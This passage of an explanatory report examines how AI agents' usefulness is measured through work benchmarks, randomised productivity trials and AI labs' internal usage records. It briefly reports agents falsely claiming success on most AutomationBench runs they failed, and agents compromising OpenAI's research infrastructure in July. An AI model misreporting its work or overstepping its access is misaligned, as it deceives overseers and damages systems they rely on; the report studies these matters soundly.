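Human grading is slow and expensive, which limits how much work the RLI can cover. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, organised around the US government's classification of occupations. By the researchers' own mapping, the RLI covers 14 of those fields and GDPval covers 16. More than 250 professionals contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned each one into a task that a program can score.

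The professional's own result serves as the answer key. Most tasks have a basic condition that the agent must meet to score at all. For example, an agent that writes instructions for a machine tool scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the grading program measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference. A few tasks need an AI judge, for example to assess a video clip. The judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall verdict.

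The main score is the share of tasks that received full marks. In the June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool came first with 24.0%, ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 came second, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code came third with 22.0%. These scores cover only about 150 public tasks out of the full 1,490. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 38% of the easiest group, 23% of the middle group and none of the 38 hardest tasks. Both models are now out of date, and current ones would probably do much better, given the gains on the RLI since July.

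Sun and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, which they attributed to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used specialised software.

Automatic scoring limits which tasks the benchmark can include. The researchers would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because no program can decide whether the result is good, but they would accept a task to rebuild an existing game closely enough for a program to compare the two. Such a task keeps much of the technical work but removes the design decisions. An agent that passed every task would show that it can reach a known answer in 55 fields, but many clients pay for work where nobody knows the answer yet.

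### GDPval and the meaning of a preference

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. An expert compares the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%.

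The AI's completion rate can be higher or lower than its preference rate, so a figure like this doesn't show that "the AI can do 74% of the work", though people often read it that way. Suppose the expert prefers the professional's quote in 26 cases out of 100. If those were close calls between two good quotes, the buyer could have used all 100 of the AI's. If the professionals' quotes were often unusable, some of the AI's 74 wins and ties could be unusable too. The figure is a minimum for the completion rate only if every professional's version is usable and the experts never prefer an unusable version to a usable one.

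The second condition is more doubtful. A quote with one wrong price can look better than a plain, correct one. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the experts were encouraged to judge as paying customers would. The RLI also compares two versions, but its graders have to decide whether a client would accept the work.

That difference in grading explains only part of the gap between 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI in the same month. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, and most require images, video or 3D models, which AI was generally weak at then. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing. About 5% of them assume a date that has since passed, so an agent with web access can look up what happened next.

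### Tests set inside a company

All three tests supply most of the material the agent needs. AutomationBench makes the agent find more of it. Zapier, a company that sells software for connecting business applications, built the test from patterns in its customers' requests. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename the lower-priority meeting, and post a message with both meetings' IDs. The simulated applications also contain irrelevant and misleading records. A program checks only the final state of the applications and gives no partial credit.

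*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported the first results in April, when the best model scored 9.9%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4%, according to Anthropic. The first scores were low partly because Zapier had made tasks harder when models completed them too easily. On simple workflows with explicit instructions, even a small model succeeded 97% of the time.

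*WorkWorlds* (2026) measures how much worse agents do when they have to find the relevant material themselves. Its designers built a company first and then wrote the tasks. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had selected the material for a task. When agents had to search everything that an employee in the role could see, they met 68.0%, and the share of the relevant evidence they reached fell from 90.4% to 72.8%. If a job had five independent criteria and the client insisted on all of them, this drop of about nine points in criteria met would cut the completion rate from 27% to 15%.

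A workday also involves other people. *CoworkerBench* (2026) puts agents in a simulated organisation with coworkers, and one of its tasks follows a financial analyst's day in simulated time. A simulated manager who departs from the plan could give away the answer or make the task impossible. To prevent this, ORGWorld (2026) uses behaviour scripted in advance, while TeachArena regenerates any reply that fails a check. Scripts should make it easier to compare agents fairly, but a scripted manager can change a rule only in ways the designers thought of, and agents may find that easier to handle than a real manager.

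### Which steps the tests include

The table uses the same seven steps as the billing job at the start.

| Step | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam | GDPval | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Supplied in a brief | Supplied by an expert | Supplied by an expert | Supplied in one instruction |
| Gather context | Supplied as files | Mostly supplied | Supplied as files, though many tasks need web research | Included, in simulated applications |
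| Execute | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Check | Agent can check its own work; graders' time doesn't count | Agent can check its own work; programs do most of the scoring | Agent can check its own work; experts' time doesn't count | Agent can check its own work; a program scores it |
| Rework | An AI critic can send work back (since July 2026) | Agent's own revisions only | Agent's own revisions only | Agent's own revisions only |
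| Approve | Imitated by graders acting as the client | Absent | Absent; experts only state a preference | Absent |
| Put into use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Imitated; changes take effect in simulated applications |

These tests cover much larger pieces of execution than a typical coding benchmark, but they add little coverage of the steps before and after it. The RLI comes closest to testing approval of the finished work, and AutomationBench does the most to test gathering context. None of the four requires an agent to work out what the client wants.

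### Why similar models can get very different scores

Anthropic's November table includes OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs. The four models below look fairly similar on it:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | AutomationBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
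| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 41.4% | 20.8% |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by two points on OSWorld but passes almost twice as many RLI projects. Accumulating errors could explain why the gap is so much larger on RLI. Suppose a project has 20 independent requirements and the client rejects the work if any of them fails. A model that meets each requirement 95.7% of the time completes 41% of projects, while one that meets each 92.6% of the time completes 21%. On a benchmark that scored the requirements separately, the two models would be about three points apart.

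Agents' Last Exam reports both partial credit and full marks. On its easiest group of tasks, with both models in the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 earned an average of 65.7% of the credit, 1.4 times Qwen3.7 Max's 46.9%. GPT-5.5 got full marks on 35.8% of the tasks, twice Qwen3.7 Max's 17.9%.

Accumulating errors can't explain why the order of the models changes, though. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, yet Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many RLI projects. Its larger budget may have helped, but the mix of work probably matters too. The RLI's organisers needed projects that graders could inspect in a web browser, so they left out work such as back-end programming and included a lot of design, animation and 3D modelling. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, with particular strengths in 3D and animation. Some of its gain on the RLI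 may therefore reflect those skills, and an accountant should expect a smaller improvement.

Two models with similar scores can be good at different tasks. In AutomationBench's first results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed.

On the RLI, as in other tests outside coding, task length is a poor predictor of whether models succeed. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects took people longer, so an RLI score can't be converted into a time horizon. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

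### What the rapid rise implies

In October 2025, an agent passed 2.5% of freelance projects, which was good evidence that benchmark scores measure something other than finished work. A year later, the best agent passes 41.3%. The argument that agents can produce parts of a project but not the whole deliverable is now much weaker, at least for projects with a clear brief.

Scores on tests like these rise partly because of how the tests are built. Designers want a test that current models fail, so a new benchmark almost always starts with a low score, and its hardest tasks may target weaknesses that developers are about to fix. This applies particularly to AutomationBench. The RLI is better evidence because its organisers collected ordinary finished projects instead of making them harder until models failed. Its main weakness as a measure of progress is that its set-up changed, which exaggerates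 how much the models improved between late 2025 and July 2026.

The earlier formula for checking and rework shows how the rise could affect a client. The median project takes 11.5 hours. This example assumes that writing the brief and checking the result take one hour, and that a person does the whole project if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Expected hours of human work | Change from 11.5 hours |
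|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 12.2 | 6% more |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | 10.7 | 7% less |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | 7.8 | 33% less |

The first increase in the score, which is sixfold, only turns a small loss into a small gain, while the next, which is less than threefold, saves a third of the work. As in the chaining example, small early savings predicted later savings poorly.

The RLI results don't settle Kapoor and colleagues' argument about organisational change, because the RLI includes no organisation. But the rise in scores shows that a large gap in execution can close within a year or so. Anyone claiming that the rest of the gap will last therefore needs evidence from the steps the RLI leaves out, not just a low score on the latest test.

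### What the tests still leave out

The RLI excludes projects that require talking to the client. Its organisers got each brief from the professional who had done the work and checked that it contained enough information to finish the job. Real clients often discover what they want by seeing a first version. The owner of the engagement ring, for example, might look at the images and decide that the old stone was better. No test in the table measures how well an agent would respond to such a change. The change could favour the agent, which can produce another version in an hour, or it could expose how little the agent understood.

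These tests also leave out liability. When an architect gives a client a floor plan with a wall in the wrong place, somebody has to pay for the mistake, whereas a grader who overlooks it loses nothing. Clients may therefore reject AI work that graders would pass, or require a qualified person to sign it off, which adds back some of the human hours the agent saved.

AutomationBench has the most realistic consequences of the four, but they happen in simulated applications that the researchers can reset. The agent doesn't have to log in or get permission to use anything. In a live system, an email sent to the wrong customer can't be taken back, so a company would probably limit what the agent can change. That would make the work safer but reduce how much of it the agent can finish alone.

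Checking an agent's work takes time. RLI graders spent 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, with a professional's finished version open beside the agent's. A client has no such version, because clients hire agents to avoid paying for one. Agents' own reports are little help. In AutomationBench's first results, the three leading models reported success in 72%, 84% and 91% of the runs they failed, often after handling some items on a list and skipping the rest.

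Failed attempts also cost money. Mazeika and colleagues calculate "autoflation", the fall in the total price of the 240 projects if clients use the cheapest method that produces acceptable work. The calculation leaves out the cost of failures, as if clients knew beforehand which projects the agent could do. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 allowed on every project in July, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, including failed attempts, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. Actual spending was lower, because the organisers set the cap high enough that most runs wouldn't reach it.

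Checking agents' work can become the main constraint even where the agents do well. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so some of the time the agents save goes into supervising them.

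## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Those tests leave out the hours people spend instructing an agent, checking its work and correcting it, but randomised trials can include them. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or which tasks people may use it for, and then compare how long the work takes or how much gets finished.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who had already taken up coding agents by March 2026 produced more research than those who hadn't. Anthropic also recruited researchers who weren't yet using such agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to its own agent, Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 submitted and posted no more papers than a control group. The early adopters' higher output may therefore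 be due more to the kind of researcher who adopts early than to the agents.

### Early trials found large gains

Most early studies found that AI helped. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a 55.8% productivity gain for developers who built a simple web server with GitHub's Copilot assistant. It also cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which completed tasks rose by 26% and less experienced developers gained more.

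Results in other office work were similar. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that professionals finished short writing tasks in about 40% less time with ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour, though they studied a gradual roll-out rather than a randomised trial. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua led a 2023 experiment with consultants that had more mixed results. GPT-4 made the consultants faster on tasks that suited it, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on one that didn't.

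According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the coding trials had two common weaknesses. Some used small artificial tasks, such as writing a web server, that resemble much of the text models train on. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without any more work getting done. For example, an engineer who splits one billing fix into three pull requests triples the pull request count.

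### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR from February to June 2025 that avoided both problems. The 16 participants were open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on their own projects. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

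On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on revisions after a colleague reviewed the code. The reported time therefore includes the developer's own checking and rework, but not the colleague's time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

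In simplified form, the estimate comes from fitting this equation to the tasks:

$$\ln(\text{time}) = a + b \times \text{AI} + c \times \ln(\text{forecast})$$

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of the time needed without AI. The proportional change in time is $e^b - 1$. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and $b$ was about 0.174, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder. The equation corrects for this, whereas a plain comparison of averages does not and gives an increase of 34%.

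### Feeling faster

Everyone whom METR asked had expected the opposite.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On average, a task that would have taken a developer 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developer believed afterwards that AI had cut the time by about 20%.

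The gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result is better established than the slowdown itself. The interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, so AI may have made almost no difference to these developers. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, their estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the times they later recorded (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But a developer who has just fixed a fault with AI has no comparison, because they never see how long the same fault would have taken by hand. Surveys that ask workers about their own gains have the same weakness, including one in which METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed.

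### Possible reasons for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten. The table lists the five supported explanations and some of the others.

| Possible explanation | Evidence from the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overrated AI and so used it too much | They expected to save 24% of their time and still believed in a 20% saving afterwards. | Likely |
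| Developers already knew the code very well | AI slowed them more on tasks of a kind they had done before. | Likely |
| The projects were large and complex | They averaged over 1.1 million lines of code, and developers said AI made stray edits in such surroundings. | Likely |
| The AI was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% often made major changes to its code. | Likely |
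| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers said it didn't know about old quirks that the code had to preserve. | Likely |
| Developers lacked practice with the tool | Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. | Unclear |
| AI led developers to do more on each task | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, which could be chance. Those who noticed themselves doing more slowed down less. | Unclear |
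| AI made the work easier instead of faster | Some said it took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. | Unclear |
| Developers used AI when they shouldn't have | Three breaches appeared in 54 screen recordings. | Unlikely |
| The models were out of date | Developers mostly used leading models of the time. | Unlikely |

Familiarity is probably the best-supported explanation, because the evidence includes a comparison between tasks within the trial as well as developers' comments. One developer who was new to a feature of the version-control system thought that AI had saved three hours. Another said that no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised piece of code. Familiarity would also explain why trials with novices or unfamiliar tasks found gains. However, Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations, and they call this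 part of their analysis speculative.

The recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. On a task lasting 119 minutes, that is roughly 11 minutes of verification and 5 minutes of waiting.

### The tasks that developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it published the results, which covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR 2026). Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

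| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. The difference between the two groups also doesn't quite fit the explanations above. If large, mature projects made AI less helpful, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers. But the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

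METR considers the new figures an unreliable guide, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. In an invented example of the problem, a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and four of them suit AI very well.

| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 24 hours | 21.6 hours | 10% |
| Four tasks that suit AI | 16 hours | 4 hours | 75% |
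| All ten | 40 hours | 25.6 hours | 36% |

The developer knows that any listed task has an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI, and doesn't want to spend four hours on a job that takes one hour with AI, so lists only the six ordinary tasks. The assignment is random, and the trial correctly finds that AI saves 10% on those six, but this is a bad estimate of the 36% that AI saves the developer overall.

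Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, though the share of tasks held back is unknown. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to join the study, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. A few left tasks unfinished after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If people tend to abandon the slowest tasks, the ones completed without AI make working by hand look faster than it is.

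METR had made this worse by cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer randomly assigned to do that 20-hour task without AI would have earned $900 for the extra 18 hours, instead of $2,700 at the old rate. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

All of these effects lower the estimate, so METR regards it as a likely lower bound on the speed-up. It is hard to say by how much. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD estimated that the overall reduction would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those present.

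That calculation is designed to favour a large speed-up, and METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. But the calculation is also based on the assumption that the missing tasks resemble the best of those that remain. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time. If even a fifth of a developer's tasks saved that much and the rest saved 6%, the average saving would be about 23%.

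The first trial also had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping tasks out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, or if they were large, open-ended and hard to write up. The 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on those developers' work as a whole, even for early 2025.

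### Several agents at once

By late 2025 some developers had also stopped working on one task at a time. They started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, and they told METR they found it hard to report the time spent on each.

Trials can mismeasure AI's effect on speed when developers work on several tasks at once. For example, a developer might give agents two tasks that would each take two hours by hand, switch between them, and finish both in three hours. If the developer logs three hours for each task, the trial will show AI making the work 50% slower, although the two tasks together took 25% less time than the four hours needed by hand. Logging an hour and a half for each would give the right answer, but developers would have to reconstruct where their attention went from minute to minute.

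METR considered several new designs. Assigning AI to whole developers instead of single tasks would stop people from choosing which tasks to enter in the trial, and it would suit parallel work better because researchers could count a week's output. It would also make recruitment harder, since half the participants would have to give up AI altogether. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept this. The simplest change is to give everyone the same task.

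### Comparing one model with another

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of the fixed-task design in which every participant had AI, which avoided the problem of people being reluctant to work without it. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (code that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

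This tests whether a better model gets more work done more directly than any trial that compares AI with no AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), an observational study, points out that the earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it. The gain from having AI can be large even if the gain from the next model is small.

Fable 5 passed nearly four times as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 4.6. But the test set-up changed between the two results, and freelance design work has little in common with the pilot's task of speeding up a script, so the two ratios can't establish how benchmark gains convert into human productivity. Amdahl's law would still predict a smaller gain for people, because the participants had to read, think and decide. The pilot's task was also verifiable, and a better model might save less time where judging the result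 is the slow part.

A larger trial has tested the same question with ordinary programmers. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* describes a one-day experiment run at a big Indian IT services firm in July and August 2026. The experiment randomly assigned employees to work with no AI, with GitHub Copilot limited to Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, or with a version of Copilot that also included the larger Sonnet and Opus models. Each person had two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The code they worked on had never appeared online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Hidden tests grade the results, so the trial will count code that passes as finished, even if a maintainer might send it back for changes.

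### Good medical advice that patients didn't use

A better model helps only if people can extract its knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

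The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three models or whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
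| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time on average. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was no different from the control group.

Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge in two ways. First, they often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more later in only seven of those. Second, participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the models'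 suggestions at random. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests didn't predict any of this. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, a cheap way to make a benchmark more realistic. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. Workplace tests that use simulated managers and coworkers may have the same problem, since a language model playing a person may give clearer explanations than the person would.

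All three models are old, and a current one might ask better questions before it answers. The participants were also role-playing, with no real symptoms and nothing at stake. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which the same gap appeared with trained users. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Physicians have the vocabulary to describe a case, so a more likely reason for the gap is that they didn't know when to prefer the model's judgment to their own.

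Trials with real patients are rarer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one from 16 clinics in Kenya, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI help in their electronic records. Among 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest.

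Such a result is hard to avoid when failures are rare. A trial needs about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in the failure rate, from 2.0% to 1.6%. It needs more if each officer treats many patients.

### More projects, no more papers

Social scientists in Anthropic's trial got two free months of Claude Code, and the surveys continued for six months. Those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They were also more likely to use AI to clean data (34% against 25%), to analyse it (42% against 35%) and to check whether their results held up under other assumptions (39% against 28%).

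Six months is a short time to finish a social-science paper, so more papers may still be finished. Alternatively, the agents may have sped up only the coding, leaving researchers with more half-finished projects and no more time to write. The results so far fit either explanation. The company reported no gain in papers from its own product, which is at least some reason to trust the figure.

The trial is harder to interpret because a quarter of the control group used AI to clean data anyway. Regular use of coding agents among the researchers Anthropic surveyed also doubled to 40% between March and October. Free access therefore raised the use of AI for these jobs by only 7 to 11 percentage points. Such a trial measures the effect of offering access, and the effect of using an agent could be much larger.

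In a much smaller study, five researchers tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers, with access to an AI agent assigned at random. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that they finished faster with the agent and recovered better when they got stuck. All five were co-authors of the study and knew when they had the agent, and nobody could check whether the reproductions were correct.

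Most of these trials also measure effects only on individuals. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 companies, without random assignment, and found that agents made coding more productive but that code review held up part of the gain. A trial within one team could miss this. If half the engineers get AI and everyone shares the same reviewers, the extra code lengthens the queue for both groups. The group with AI still releases more than the other, even if the team releases hardly any more than before.

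### Results about last year's models

By the time a trial's results are published, the models it tested are usually old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the medical-advice trial that used it appeared in February 2026. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, time horizons grow about tenfold in that period. Anthropic's trial took nine months, from a launch in March to results in December, but at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons still grow nearly sixfold in that time.

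Some of the delay is unavoidable. Researchers have to recruit people, wait for them to do the work and sometimes wait again for outcomes such as papers or recoveries. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists before its trial could measure anything. More precise estimates also take longer, because they need more data. The interval for METR's new recruits was 24 percentage points wide. Its width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly six times as many tasks.

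An old trial remains good evidence of how far test scores overstated a model's usefulness at the time, but it is weak evidence of the size of the effect today. The METR participant who wrote about the first trial thought that people would be wrong to cite its result even three months later, though many still do. Forecasters need a trend, which a series of identical trials would show, but METR's second attempt shows how improvements in the models undermine such a series. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* describes a growing feeling that developers are now at least 50% faster with AI, and calls a repeat of the original measurements unlikely.

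Comparing models with each other could keep such a series going. If people with Fable 5 are 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, and a later trial finds the same ratio between Fable 5 and its successor, multiplying the two ratios gives a speedup of about 3.2 from Opus 4.6 to the successor, and nobody has to work without AI. The trials would need new tasks from time to time, because there is a limit to how fast a script can run, and each new task might not measure the same thing as the last.

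## Records of AI use inside AI research organisations

AI companies can see how their own staff work with the newest models without running a trial. Their records are weeks old when published, and some cover models that nobody outside the company has used. However, the records have no control group, and each company decides what to release.

If better models lead to more finished work anywhere, they should do so at AI labs. The staff know the models well, get them before the public does and hardly have to think about the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher used over $600 worth of coding agents a day at public prices, and that use at the 90th percentile was over $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400. Much of the work is also quick to check, because a test or a training run soon shows whether the code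 did what it should. Labs can usually reorganise their research around agents without asking a regulator. Their results are therefore an optimistic case for other employers.

Labs have some institutional friction. In July, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reworked their set-ups.

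### From activity to outcome

Labs publish figures ranging from counts of activity, which are easy to collect, to the pace of progress, which is what forecasters want. Any of these figures can rise without AI speeding up research.

| Measure | Published figure | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Longer or less useful code |
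| Agent use | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday at OpenAI in mid-August | Agents that repeat each other's work or pursue dead ends |
| Tasks completed | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October | Researchers handing over easier tasks |
| Share of work led by AI | 26% at Anthropic in August | AI taking on work that nobody would otherwise have done |
| Pace of capability gains | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic | More computing power, more staff, or benchmarks that suit the new models |

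### Code written

Anthropic's securities filing is the source of the 90% figure in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The figure measures who wrote the code, and engineers still direct and review much of it. The AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

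The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much the total amount of code has grown. A 90% share would mean ten times as much code if engineers typed as much as before and Claude's code was added on top, but no increase if Claude only replaced their typing.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. That would be a more than fivefold rise in one quarter, so the two figures may count different things, or much of the extra code may be worth little.

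Epoch AI has tried to measure the amount of work instead of the amount of code, using the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Three leading AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change OpenAI merged without using AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours of work. Nobody can do that much by hand in a day, so this is good evidence of some uplift from AI, provided the estimates are roughly right. The code is public, so anyone can check the evidence.

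In February 2026 METR used transcripts, the logs of what a coding agent and its user did in each session, to estimate how much faster its own technical staff worked on tasks where they used an agent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times as fast. These are better read as upper limits, because they leave out work done without an agent and count the full time a person would need for jobs that they would otherwise have skipped or done more simply.

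### Tasks completed

In September, OpenAI started reporting completed tasks, which are closer to finished work. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was unclear. If most of those sessions were failures, the published success rates are too high.

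Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in the four-to-eight-hour group, over half of the tasks counted as successes for the agent needed at least one intervention, in which the researcher had to notice that the agent was going wrong and redirect it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November and estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that these figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers probably don't delegate tasks they are sure an agent will fail, so the success rate on all of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks is likely to be lower.

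Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts these uneven results with bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

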